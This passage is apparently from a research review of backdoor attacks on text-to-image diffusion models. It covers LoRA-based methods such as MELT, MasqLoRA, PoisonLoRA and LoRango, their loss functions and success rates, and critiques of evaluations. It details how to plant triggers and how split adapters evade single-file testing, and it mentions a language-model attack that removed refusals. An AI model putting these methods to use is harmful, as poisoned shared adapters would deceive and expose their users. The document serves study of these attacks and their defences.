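Ordinary training of all three text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 adjusts 5.6 billion weights. Chen, Jeong and colleagues therefore developed MELT (Multi-Encoder Lightweight Attacks), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains LoRA adapters in the attention and feed-forward layers of the encoders that each target requires. The losses are the same as before.

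| Target | Success, full training of the smallest set | Success, MELT | Weights trained by MELT | Share of all encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 97.8% | 99% | 11.40 million | 0.20% |
| Object | 100% | 99% | 6.32 million | 0.11% |
| Style | 99.6% | 100% | 8.06 million | 0.14% |
| Action | 76% | 77% | 8.06 million | 0.14% |

The adapters worked as well as full training for every kind of target. Chen, Jeong and colleagues say that they train less than 0.2% of the encoder parameters. This is true for three targets, but the whole-prompt attack trains 0.204%. The percentages are also smaller because the total includes T5-XXL's parameters even when the attack doesn't change that encoder. For the object target, the number of weights MELT trains is 0.9% of the number in CLIP-G.

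MELT also worked on two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. On both, it replaced objects in every test image, and its success rates for whole prompts and styles were between 94% and 100%. These tests used only one target of each kind.

For an attacker, the absolute size matters more than the percentage. At two bytes per number, the largest of these adapters would be about 23 megabytes, while the three full encoders would be about 11 gigabytes.

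## Backdoors carried by LoRA adapters

MELT's adapters contain only a backdoor. The adapters people download have an advertised purpose, such as drawing a certain car or imitating oil paint, and few people would keep one that failed at it. So an attacker has to make the backdoor and the advertised function work in the same adapter.

### What changes when the carrier is an add-on

The base model stays clean, so comparing it with the official release does not reveal the backdoor. Unloading the adapter removes the backdoor, unless someone has already merged the adapter into the base model.

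The standard for ordinary prompts also changes. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the base model, $\Delta$ an honest adapter for the advertised subject and $\hat\Delta$ the backdoored one. For a prompt $y$ without the trigger, the attacker wants

$$f_{\theta+\hat\Delta}(y) \approx f_{\theta+\Delta}(y)$$

The baseline for a backdoored LoRA adapter is a clean adapter rather than the base model, because people download adapters to change the base model's pictures.

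Adapters are also very common. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which LoRA files made up over 70% of a sample of 10,000 image models. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues), a study of language models, argues that people are more willing to try an adapter than a full model from an unknown source, because trying an adapter takes almost no effort.

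The advertised subject also makes a natural part of the trigger. Someone who has loaded a car adapter will type "car" in most prompts, so the trigger "cool car" requires only one more everyday word. The difficulty is that the adapter must produce something else for "cool car" while still producing the advertised car for "car".

### A trigger phrase and the word inside it

Lyu and colleagues, who presented the MasqLoRA attack at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, first tried training an ordinary adapter on a mixture of clean pairs, such as "car" with photographs of cars, and poisoned pairs, such as "cool car" with photographs of cats. About 30% of the pairs were poisoned, but the target appeared in only 5.4% of triggered images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

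They attribute the failure to "semantic conflict". The embeddings of "car" and "cool car" are close together, but the training data pair them with very different pictures, so the two kinds of example push the same weights in opposite directions. They argue that a low-rank update acts like a filter that lets broad, smooth changes through and blocks sharp local ones.

The closer two embeddings are, the more slowly a single linear layer learns to give them different outputs. In Liu and Zhang's formulation, each training example changes the adapter's correction to a key or value layer by an error signal multiplied by the token's embedding, so two examples with similar embeddings change nearly the same weights. Suppose that the embeddings of "car" and "cool car" both have length one, that their cosine similarity is 0.95, and that the two occur equally often. Under gradient descent on a squared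 error, the layer learns what the two outputs have in common at a rate proportional to $1+0.95$, and the difference between them at a rate proportional to $1-0.95$, which is 39 times slower.

If clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, the common part that the layer learns first is mostly "car". This fits the measurements better than the erratic output that Lyu and colleagues predict from the conflict. For each triggered image, they divided the CLIP similarity to the target's description by the similarity to the description of a car. The ratio averaged 0.71 for the failed adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests that the model still mostly generated cars.

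### How MasqLoRA moves the trigger

MasqLoRA trains adapters for the text encoder and the denoiser together. Its main addition is a loss that directly trains the encoder to give the trigger the target's embedding. Once "cool car" has the embedding of "cat", the denoiser needs little extra training, as in the attacks on the text encoder.

Let $E_a$ be the trigger's embedding with the adapter in place. The frozen base encoder supplies two fixed reference points, the target's embedding $E_p$ ("cat") and the embedding $E_n$ of the benign word ("car"). With $s_p$ for the cosine between $E_a$ and $E_p$, and $s_n$ for the cosine between $E_a$ and $E_n$, the loss is

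$$L_{\text{con}} = (1-s_p)^2 + (1+s_n)^2$$

This is a contrastive loss, which pulls one pair of vectors together and pushes another pair apart. The first term shrinks as the trigger's embedding approaches that of "cat", and the second shrinks as the trigger's embedding moves away from that of "car". Rickrolling's backdoor loss also pulls the trigger's embedding towards the target's, but it has no term that pushes it away from another embedding.

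Lyu and colleagues describe the aim as making the trigger a precise alias for the target, but minimising this loss alone would push the trigger well past the target. Suppose that "cat" and "car" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the trigger lands exactly on "cat", the loss is $0^2+1.5^2=2.25$. The loss reaches its minimum, $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$, when the trigger's cosine similarity is 0.5 with "cat" and $-0.5$ with "car". The ordinary denoising loss presumably limits this overshoot, since the images still have to show recognisable cats.

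The loss also has no term that preserves the original meaning of "car". Only the clean training images do that, and when Lyu and colleagues gave the contrastive loss too much weight, "car" began to produce cats as well.

MasqLoRA's other addition concerns the time steps. Generation begins with the noisiest steps, which settle the overall layout of a picture, and the later ones fill in detail. Lyu and colleagues therefore make errors on poisoned examples count for more at the noisy end:

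$$w(t) = 1 + I_{\text{poison}}\,\alpha\,\frac{t}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of steps, $t=T$ is the noisiest step, $I_{\text{poison}}$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha=5$, an error on a poisoned example counts six times as much at the noisiest step as at the very end.

The noisy steps also matter because the denoiser relies most on the caption when the training picture is almost pure noise. When a picture of a cat contains only a little noise, the cat is still visible and the caption adds little information. Training on the noisy steps should therefore have the most effect on what the denoiser learns "cool car" to mean.

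The complete loss adds the two parts, with $\lambda$ as the weight of the contrastive term:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[w(t)\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right] + \lambda\, I_{\text{poison}}\,L_{\text{con}}$$

### MasqLoRA's results

In the main test, Lyu and colleagues redirected "cool car" to a cat, a dog or a plane. For each target, they generated 5,000 images from "a photo of a cool car" and 5,000 from "a photo of a car", then averaged the results across targets. The CLIP score, FID and LPIPS in the table come from the images generated with "a photo of a car".

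| Adapter | Success rate | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS | Adapter weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0% | 32.36 | – | – | 11 million |
| Plain poisoned training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.4% | 32.26 | 15.54 | 0.117 | 15 million |
| MasqLoRA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.8% | 31.42 | 15.97 | 0.118 | 28 million |
| Honest, SDXL | 0% | 32.61 | – | – | 140 million |
| Plain poisoned training, SDXL | 4.9% | 32.31 | 15.49 | 0.114 | 180 million |
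| MasqLoRA, SDXL | 99.6% | 32.01 | 15.79 | 0.117 | 210 million |

The backdoor almost always worked, and the pictures of plain cars changed little. The LPIPS figures measure how much each adapter's images differ from those of a benign adapter. MasqLoRA scored 0.118 and the adapter whose backdoor failed scored 0.117, so most of MasqLoRA's difference from the benign adapter probably comes from training the two separately rather than from the backdoor. The CLIP score fell by about one point on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 0.6 on SDXL.

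Lyu and colleagues list these FID and LPIPS figures beside those of BadT2I, the personalisation attack and EvilEdit, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The researchers measured the older attacks against the clean base model and the backdoored adapters against a benign adapter.

Both prompts in the test are also very short. The adapter separates "a photo of a car" from "a photo of a cool car", but the test doesn't show what happens with "a fast car" or "a cool red car in the rain". Liu and Zhang trained 240 MasqLoRA adapters with several triggers and targets, and found that they separate prompts less sharply than this test suggests. In the attacks they examined, most words close to the trigger in the embedding space also activated the backdoor, as did most fragments of longer triggers.

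In a second scenario, the adapter imitated an artistic style and the trigger was a common phrase placed before the style's name. Across six styles and six kinds of unsafe content, success rates ranged from 75.1% to 88.1%. Lyu and colleagues don't explain why this worked less well than the car test. One difference is that a style affects the entire picture, so the advertised style and the unsafe content have to appear in the same image.

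### PoisonLoRA starts from an existing adapter

*Customization under Fire* (Chen et al., presented at the security conference CCS in 2026) describes a pair of attacks called PoisonLoRA. Both start with someone else's benign adapter, and neither uses a trigger phrase that contains the adapter's own word.

In the attack they call concept hijacking, the trigger is an ordinary keyword. In one example, "sportswear" makes a brand's logo appear on the clothes. The honest adapter serves as the teacher and generates a small set of pictures in its own style. Each picture gets an altered copy, with the keyword added to the caption and the logo added to the image. A new adapter, the student, then learns from both sets:

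$$L_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta+\hat\Delta}(z_b,t,c_b)-\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta}(z_b,t,c_b)\rVert_2^2\right], \qquad L_{\text{hijack}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta+\hat\Delta}(z_a,t,c_a)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_b$ and $c_b$ are the noisy latent and text embedding of an unaltered picture, and $z_a$ and $c_a$ are those of an altered one. The distillation loss makes the student copy the teacher's style, and the hijacking loss teaches it the logo. A third term, the usual denoising loss on the unaltered pictures, stabilises training.

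In the attack called task injection, the trigger is a meaningless code that only the attacker knows, and the target is content that a platform would forbid. This version needs no pictures. It changes the adapter's corrections to the key and value matrices until the code $c_s$ gives the same keys and values as a description of the target $c_t$, while ordinary prompts $c_b$ keep theirs:

$$\lVert (W+\hat{\Delta W})c_s-(W+\Delta W)c_t\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert (W+\hat{\Delta W})c_b-(W+\Delta W)c_b\rVert_2^2$$

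This is close to EvilEdit's objective with a list of protected prompts, except that the base matrix $W$ stays fixed and the adapter contains the whole change. A language model generates varied wordings of both the target and ordinary prompts.

Chen and colleagues train both versions to tolerate changes that users make. An attacker can't know which base model a user will combine with the adapter, or at what strength. If the base weights shift by $\delta_\theta$ and the strength $\alpha$ shifts by $\delta_\alpha$, the combined weights are

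$$\theta+\delta_\theta+(\alpha+\delta_\alpha)\hat\Delta = \theta+\alpha\left(\hat\Delta+\frac{\delta_\theta+\delta_\alpha\hat\Delta}{\alpha}\right)$$

Both changes therefore look like a single disturbance of the adapter. At each training step, the method estimates the small disturbance that would raise the loss most and updates the adapter to keep the loss low under that disturbance. The equivalence is only approximate, because a low-rank adapter can't reproduce every possible change to a base model.

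Chen and colleagues tested four targets, each with five adapters. They also ran seven comparison methods, including plain training on poisoned data and older attacks modified to work with adapters. These methods used 50 training images, 10 of them poisoned. The false triggers in the table come from prompts that contained the adapter's own word but not the backdoor's trigger.

| Target | Trigger | Average success, PoisonLoRA | False triggers | Best comparison method |
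|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address printed on the picture | Ordinary word | 93.4% | 2% | 0% |
| Brand logo | Ordinary word | 92.7% | 0–6% | 7.4% |
| Sexual content | Secret code | 88.9% | 0–6% | 2.0% |
| Bloody content | Secret code | 97.0% | 0% | 0% |

The 7.4% rate for the logo is not evidence of a backdoor, because adapters without one drew the brand's logo in 4.4% to 11.0% of images when the prompt mentioned sportswear, and the base model alone did so in 13.8%.

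The backdoored adapters still performed their advertised function well enough to satisfy human evaluators, who compared images from ten backdoored adapters with images from the originals. They preferred the backdoored version 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the adapter.

But the backdoor and the advertised style do affect each other. With one adapter, the web address appeared in 97.8% of images when the prompt contained both the keyword and the adapter's style word, but in only 10.8% with the keyword alone. This barely weakens the attack, since people who load a style adapter usually ask for the style. With a line-drawing adapter, however, asking for the style weakened the backdoor. Its secret code produced bloody content in 98.0% of images when used alone, but in only 28.4% when the prompt also asked for the line-drawing style.

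### Is low rank really the obstacle?

Lyu and colleagues argue that plain training fails because a trigger close to a benign word makes learning hard, and the adapter's low rank prevents it from overcoming this difficulty. The first claim has better evidence than the second.

In a single linear layer, a rank-one change $uv^T$ can alter the output for "cool car" and leave the output for "car" alone. This works if $v$ is orthogonal to the embedding of "car" but not to that of "cool car", and such a $v$ exists whenever the two embeddings point in different directions. Closer embeddings require a longer $v$ but no higher rank. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, $v$ is about 3.2 times as long as it would be for orthogonal embeddings. A longer $v$ takes more training to reach and may disturb other words.

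Lyu and colleagues also tested EvilEdit, which makes only low-rank changes, and it succeeded in 98.3% of images. This shows that a low-rank change can separate a phrase from the word inside it, although the comparison isn't exact because EvilEdit doesn't have to deliver an advertised subject as well. Chen and Zhu, who analysed backdoors in text encoders, similarly describe them as low-rank deformations centred on the target.

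Lyu and colleagues varied one part of MasqLoRA at a time, but these ablations don't show whether low rank is what makes plain poisoned training fail. Setting the weight of the contrastive loss to zero made the success rate low, so guiding the embedding directly clearly matters. Changing the emphasis on early denoising steps mainly affected how clear the target looked and affected success only indirectly. Both findings help explain why MasqLoRA works, but not why plain poisoned training fails. If low rank were the cause, plain poisoned training should start to work at a higher rank, but the rank test used the full method, which already came close to perfect success with ranks of 8 in the text encoder and 16 in the denoiser. Lyu and colleagues also didn't measure the opposing gradients that their explanation relies on.

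The comparison also gave MasqLoRA more capacity. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its adapter had 28 million weights and the plainly trained one had 15 million, which weakens an argument about limited capacity. On SDXL the gap was proportionally much smaller, 210 million against 180 million, and the success rates were almost the same as on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the extra weights probably don't explain the result.

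PoisonLoRA limits the explanation further, because plain training also failed there even though the triggers had no close benign neighbour. A secret code doesn't contain the adapter's word, and a logo on a shirt doesn't contradict the rest of the scene, so something else must have made the training fail. Plain poisoned training reached 0% for the web address and the bloody content, and about 1% for the sexual content. Huang and colleagues' existing-token attack, modified to work with an adapter, reached at most 3.2% for any target.

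Chen and colleagues blame the combination of low rank and little data. They do have evidence that rank matters, since the success rate of their own hijacking attack with the web address rose from near zero at rank 4 to over 95% at rank 32. But the higher rank may have been necessary for the target and not for the trigger. The base model can already draw a cat, whereas it was never trained on this web address and has to learn its letters.

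The amount of data may matter more. VillanDiffusion, an older attack that adds its text trigger to the end of an ordinary prompt, had a success rate of 0% to 7.2% when Chen and colleagues refitted it to train an adapter on their 50 images. Liu and Zhang trained 120 VillanDiffusion adapters on many more images than hobbyists usually collect, and report that these produced both ordinary and backdoored pictures well. However, they give no success rates, and their adapters didn't also have to produce an advertised subject, so the amount of data may not be the only reason the results differ.

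Most plausibly, a benign word close to the trigger slows learning, and ten poisoned pictures, or a minority of poisoned pairs, provide too little signal to overcome this. MasqLoRA's contrastive loss helps because it supplies the missing signal directly. None of these studies trained plain poisoned adapters at several ranks, with triggers at several distances from the benign word, which would separate the possible causes.

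### LoRango splits the backdoor between two files

MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA each put the whole backdoor in one file and activate it with text. *LoRango* (September 2026) splits the backdoor between two adapters, each of which also has a legitimate function. Loading both adapters together triggers the backdoor, so it works with an ordinary prompt. An earlier study of language models, *Colluding LoRA* (2026), used the same idea to stop a model from refusing requests.

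One adapter, the Signature, adds a faint pattern to the denoiser's internal activations. The other, the Payload, contains two branches whose effects nearly cancel. The Signature's pattern shifts only one branch, so the two no longer cancel, and the remaining effect steers the image towards the target. Each Payload responds strongly only to its own Signature's pattern.

This requires a part of the network that is not linear. Let $h_S$, $h_P$ and $h_{S+P}$ be the activations with the Signature, with the Payload and with both, and $h_0$ those of the base model. The effect that belongs to the combination alone is

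$$I = h_{S+P} - h_S - h_P + h_0$$

Two adapters that each do nothing suspicious can have a joint effect that neither has alone, because the denoiser contains gates, which multiply one signal by a nonlinear function of another. If the adapters' effects simply added up, $I$ would be zero and the pair would do nothing suspicious either.

Matched pairs of adapters produced the target in 97.9% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL. With only one of the two adapters loaded, the rate was 2.8% to 4.6%, and with clean adapters it was zero. Each rate comes from 3,000 images. In a smaller test of four targets (a changed subject, style, material and scene layout), matched pairs succeeded in 98% to 100% of images, with 100 images per target.

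LoRA files from different pairs rarely activate the target when combined. With four pairs, mismatched combinations activated it in 0.5% of 1,200 cases. With eight pairs, none did in 5,600 cases, but each file used alone changed the images about twice as much as with four pairs.

An ablation with 100 images per condition shows that the cancellation makes the attack more reliable and keeps the images from each file used alone close to those of its benign original. Removing the part that suppresses unmatched signals inside the network lowered the success rate of matched pairs from 99% to 66%. Removing the part that suppresses leftover effects in the output lowered it only to 97%, but raised the average squared difference between a single file's images and those of its benign original from 0.005 to 0.071. Removing both parts lowered the success rate to 51% and raised the difference to 0.114.

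The results for newer models are preliminary. LoRango succeeded in 95% of images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on FLUX.1, but each condition had only 20 images, so the FLUX.1 result is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. In the same test, MasqLoRA succeeded in 20% and 25% of images on these two models. In a separate test with 3,000 images on SDXL, MasqLoRA reached 90.3%, well below the 99.6% that its inventors report.

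### Checking files one at a time

Loading one adapter, generating pictures and looking for anything unexpected can catch a backdoor only if the trigger is present. In MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA, the trigger is a word, which a tester can search for. Lyu and colleagues propose comparing the similarity of pairs such as "car" and "cool car" with and without the adapter, and Liu and Zhang's scanner goes through the whole vocabulary. LoRango's trigger is another file, so there is no trigger word to find, and testing each file by itself shows the advertised function working as it should.

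The single files still produce the target sometimes. At a rate of 2.8%, about three in every 100 test pictures would show it. A tester who didn't know the target could easily dismiss these pictures as the occasional failures that every image generator produces.

Adapters can be tested in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A platform with 10,000 adapters would need 10,000 tests to check each one alone and almost 50 million to check every pair, and many users load three or more together. A user only needs to test the combination they intend to run. To check a pair, they could generate images from the same prompt and starting noise with each adapter alone and then with both, which would reveal a subject that appears only when the two are combined. Harmless adapters also interfere with each other, so a strange result is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove there is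 a backdoor.

The practical threat to users depends on how often someone loads the two matching files together, which the LoRango study doesn't estimate. The study also tests single files only by the pictures they produce. A Payload's weights must contain the opposing branches even when their effects cancel, and whether inspecting the weights could detect those branches remains untested.

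## What each method costs, and why reported success rates disagree

Researchers usually measure the resources an attack needs by computing time, training examples and changed weights, and attacks often rank differently on each. For example, an adapter of a few megabytes can take longer to make than a backdoor that alters every weight of the denoiser. Reported success rates vary even more. Those for EvilEdit range from 0% to 100%, depending on who ran the attack and how.

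### Time, examples and changed weights

Wang and colleagues timed EvilEdit and three older attacks on one A800, a data-centre GPU. The table combines their figures with measurements that Li and colleagues and Lin and colleagues made on A6000 workstation GPUs. It also lists the sizes of two kinds of backdoored adapter. All rows are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Attack | Time to plant | Training examples | Weights changed | Source |
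|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 43,962 s (12.2 hours) | 500 image-text pairs | 860 million | Wang and colleagues |
| DreamBooth | 144 s | 6 images | 860 million | Wang and colleagues |
| Textual Inversion | 2,352 s | 6 images | 768 | Lin and colleagues |
| Rickrolling | 64 s | 635,561 captions | 123 million | Wang and colleagues |
| EvilEdit, target in words | 1 s | None | 19.2 million | Wang and colleagues |
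| EvilEdit, target as a picture | 1 s, after 301 s of preparation | The target picture | 19.2 million | Wang and colleagues |
| TWIST | 25 s | None | 2.4 million | Li and colleagues |
| MasqLoRA adapter | Not reported | A small set of images | 28 million | Lyu and colleagues |
| LoRango, two adapters | Not reported | Not reported | 8.2 million | *LoRango* |

By these figures, EvilEdit is about 44,000 times faster than BadT2I, but Lin and colleagues measured 17 seconds for EvilEdit and 3.8 hours for BadT2I, a ratio of roughly 800. EvilEdit is the fastest attack in both comparisons, but the size of its lead depends on what the timing includes. Loading and saving a model of several gigabytes takes longer than a one-second calculation, which may account for the other 16 seconds. DreamBooth's times also vary, from 118 seconds in Li and colleagues' test to 2,663 seconds in Lin and colleagues' benchmark,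 probably because the teams trained for different numbers of steps.

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to computing time. In the benchmark, Textual Inversion took 39 minutes and DreamBooth 44, although Textual Inversion adjusts one vector of 768 numbers and DreamBooth adjusts 860 million weights. The times are similar because both methods run the whole denoiser on every training picture and trace the error back through it. EvilEdit changes 25,000 times as many numbers as Textual Inversion in a fraction of the time, because it uses a formula and never runs the denoiser.

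Researchers also count weights in different ways. Li and colleagues claim an eightfold reduction over EvilEdit by counting every entry of each edited matrix, although both edits have low rank. *LoRango* lists EvilEdit at 2.57 billion weights on SDXL, the size of the entire denoiser, but EvilEdit changes only the key and value matrices.

The counts of training examples cover very different kinds of data. Rickrolling's 635,561 examples are lines of text from a public collection, so an attacker needs to do little more than download them. Lin and colleagues, who count only poisoned examples, give 25,600. Six photographs of one particular person or product may be harder to obtain. BadT2I needs only 500 pairs, but its long training takes up most of the resources it requires.

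Preparation can take longer than planting the backdoor. When the target is a picture, EvilEdit spends 301 of its 302 seconds finding a text embedding that reproduces the picture. That is about twice as long as DreamBooth took in the same comparison, though EvilEdit succeeded more often. The EvilEdit paper lists this version as needing no samples, although it can't run without the target picture. Other editing methods also need preparation that a planting time may leave out. REDEditing needs a list of related attributes, and SemBackdoor needs statistics on ordinary text, which an attacker could compute once and reuse.

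A backdoored adapter must also work as described, which adds to the work of making it. Lyu and colleagues say MasqLoRA takes few resources to train, but they report only the number of passes through the data (25), not the training time. For two of the four LoRango targets, the backdoor took about 10,000 training updates, in addition to 3,000 for each harmless adapter it started from. BadT2I's object version took 8,000 steps. These counts show that a small adapter file can require long training, but not which attack took longer, because the work per step differs.

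None of these time or memory requirements would stop a determined attacker. BadT2I takes 12 hours on a single GPU, which is one overnight run. Memory may matter more to someone working at home, since many consumer graphics cards have 8 to 16 gigabytes, but TWIST needs only about 4 gigabytes at its peak and would fit on these cards.

### Training only part of the denoiser

EvilEdit and TWIST save time by avoiding training on images, but an attacker who needs such training can still limit it to part of the model. A U-Net first shrinks the latent image to a coarser grid and then enlarges it again through up-sampling blocks. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains only selected up-sampling blocks, using the ordinary denoising loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

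Wu, Pan and colleagues compared the cost with that of three older attacks, using 20,000 training examples on an A40 data-centre GPU.

| Attack | Part trained | Weights trained | GPU memory | Time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser and text encoder | 1,066 million | 21.4 GB | 9.5 hours |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
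| BadBlocks | Up-sampling blocks | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

BadBlocks needs 70% less memory and 81% less time than BadT2I. Part of the saving comes from training fewer weights, because training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. The position of the trained blocks also helps. The software traces the error backwards from the denoiser's output and can stop at the earliest layer it has to adjust, and up-sampling blocks are close to the output. Textual Inversion trains only a single vector, but that vector is at the start of the path, so the software has to trace the error all the way back.

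BadBlocks is fast for an attack that trains the denoiser, but not for a backdoor attack in general. It used five passes through the data, which took about seven hours, while other teams planted a Rickrolling backdoor in one to five minutes. Wu, Pan and colleagues report 3.2 hours for a single pass of Rickrolling, which is hard to reconcile with those times. They mention a batch size of one in a related test, which would slow training greatly but may not fully explain the difference.

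In tests on three models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the backdoor worked in more than 99.8% of cases. The tests measured how closely each output resembled the target image, using LPIPS and SSIM, an older formula that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. This success rate therefore isn't comparable with those for turning a cat into a zebra.

Other tests by the team also suggest that planting a backdoor doesn't require training most of the denoiser. The team applied the same restriction to BadDiffusion, an attack that uses an image as its trigger. Memory use fell from about 18.3 to 5.6 gigabytes and time per pass from more than three hours to 1.5 hours, while the success rate stayed near 98%. Training more blocks didn't reliably strengthen the backdoor and sometimes weakened it, but training only one kind of layer within a block was not enough. The restricted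 training also reproduced detailed target images poorly when less than 10% of the training data was poisoned.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced a second way to save computation in *STEDiff*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They found that when an attacker plants a backdoor, the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, build up abnormally in certain parts of the model, and that only a limited subset of the denoising time steps is critical. Their attack, STEBA, exploits redundancy in both the weights and the time steps to plant a backdoor up to 15.07 times faster and with up to 82% less GPU memory.

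For comparison, BadBlocks is about 5.4 times faster per pass than BadT2I. The two speedups come from different tests, so they don't show how much the choice of time steps adds. Even with the full 15-fold speedup, BadT2I's 12 hours of training would still take about 49 minutes. The finding about time steps fits the design of MasqLoRA, which weights errors on poisoned examples more heavily at the noisiest steps.

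### The same attacks in different tests

Several teams have re-run the older attacks to compare them with their own. The next table shows how much the resulting success rates differ. The original figures are those reported in each attack's own paper, except the 69.4% for BadT2I, which is the average of its two object-replacement results.

| Test | Base model | Trigger and target | Test prompts | Judge | EvilEdit | Personalisation | BadT2I |
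|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | 100% | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | "beautiful cat" to zebra | One short template | ViT classifier | 100% | 69.8% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Four plain nouns, such as "dog" to cat | 50 templates | ViT classifier | 12.75% | 74.6% | – |
| Lyu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | "cool car" to cat, dog or plane | One short template | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.3% | 82.5% | 75.2% |
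| *LoRango* | SDXL | Differs between attacks | Not stated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 89.6% | 54.1% |

Each rate comes from hundreds or thousands of images, so random variation can't explain gaps this large. But almost every row changes several conditions at once, so the table alone can't show which ones matter.

The name "personalisation" covers two attacks, Textual Inversion and DreamBooth. The 99.3% success rate is for Textual Inversion. The three later tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 list 860 million changed weights, which fits only DreamBooth, whose original average was about 92%. Part of the apparent drop from 99.3% therefore comes from comparing two attacks. The SDXL test lists 768 million changed weights, which fits neither, because DreamBooth would change all 2.57 billion weights of that denoiser and Textual Inversion only a few thousand numbers.

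Reported success rates depend partly on which model judges the images. A ViT (vision transformer) classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o can answer questions about it. Lin and colleagues scored the same attacks with both a ViT classifier and GPT-4o, and success rates were 1 to 24 percentage points higher with GPT-4o. The original tests of personalisation and BadT2I were even more lenient, because their classifiers could give only two answers.

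The choice of judge clearly affects reported success rates, but it can't explain why EvilEdit scored 100% in one test and 12.75% in another, because both used a ViT classifier. In Li and colleagues' test, Rickrolling and TWIST scored about 90% with the same classifier and targets. EvilEdit seems to have changed the images little. For the edit from dog to cat, its images had a CLIP score of 17.5 with the target description, compared with 15.3 for the clean model and 23.2 for Rickrolling.

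**The trigger and the target.** Li and colleagues varied the pair of concepts and kept the model, templates and classifier the same:

| Trigger and target | EvilEdit | Personalisation | Rickrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" to cat | 2.2% | 97.2% | 87.4% |
| "car" to cow | 2.8% | 36.0% | 89.2% |
| "elephant" to zebra | 25.4% | 87.0% | 96.8% |
| "cake" to pizza | 20.6% | 78.2% | 88.0% |

Changing only the concepts moved the personalisation attack's success rate from 36% to 97%, so a paper that tests a single trigger and target can make an attack look excellent or poor. There is no standard pair to test. For example, *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a detection paper, uses "beautiful dog" as the trigger and a zebra as the target for EvilEdit, but a special token and a toy dog for DreamBooth.

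The table doesn't show whether the trigger or the target matters more, because both change in every row. EvilEdit can succeed with ordinary targets, at least when its inventors run it. Wang and colleagues planted five backdoors in one model, with targets that included a llama, a lemon and a banana, and reported a 99.5% success rate. Their triggers were phrases such as "mb pen" and "tq dog" rather than plain nouns.

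Varied prompts are a plausible reason for EvilEdit's low score in Li and colleagues' test, since an edit computed for one embedding may work less well in other sentences. EvilEdit's two highest scores both come from one short template, "a photo of a" followed by the trigger. Li and colleagues generated ten images from each of 50 templates, one of which was "a photo of" followed by the noun. If EvilEdit always worked in that template and never in the others, it would score 2%, close to the 2.2% and 2.8% in the first two rows. But an attack that rarely works in any template could score the same, and the averages can't distinguish the two cases.

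Two facts suggest that prompts are not the main cause. Most of the 50 templates are as short as the original one, for example "a drawing of" or "a sketch of". Guo and colleagues also measured an 82.0% success rate for EvilEdit with 100 varied prompts and the single-word trigger "cat". So varied prompts and a plain noun as the trigger don't by themselves make the attack fail, although that test used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a zebra as the target.

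**The base model.** Li and colleagues also ran the dog-to-cat attack on three models.

| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Personalisation | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Rickrolling | 91% | 0% | 79% |

All these rates are whole percentages, which suggests that each comes from as few as 100 images. They differ somewhat from the rates in the previous table for the same pair. The base model appears to matter, but no model is consistently the hardest to attack. Lin and colleagues found that most attacks worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on 1.5, and suggest that 2.0's more varied training data makes it more robust. But the base model can't explain all the differences, because rates also vary between studies of the same model. On SDXL, EvilEdit scored 13% here and 73.2% in the LoRango study, and personalisation scored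 50% here and 89.6% in that study.

Even after accounting for these causes, EvilEdit's 12.75% success rate is unusually low. Li and colleagues blame unstable matrix calculations, which they think prevent the method from working across different targets, but they didn't test this. A different strength of the penalty $\lambda$ seems an unlikely cause, because Wang and colleagues found the success rate fairly stable over a wide range of settings. There may also have been a problem in the re-run. Rickrolling's 0% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 suggests this too, since that attack worked well on the other two models. This remains a guess, because nobody has published a test that repeats both set-ups and changes one condition at a time.

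The cause of EvilEdit's low score matters because Li and colleagues use that score to advertise a 78% improvement over the best method of 2024. The figure is the difference in percentage points between TWIST's 91% and EvilEdit's 12.75%. Rickrolling, from 2022, reached 90.35% in the same comparison, so TWIST led the strongest older attack by less than one point.

In all four re-tests, the team running the test got the highest success rate with its own method. This is partly because people rarely publish an attack that works worse than older ones. But the team also chooses the trigger, target and prompts, and knows its own method's settings better than those of other methods, which may raise its own result.

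### Five attacks on one task

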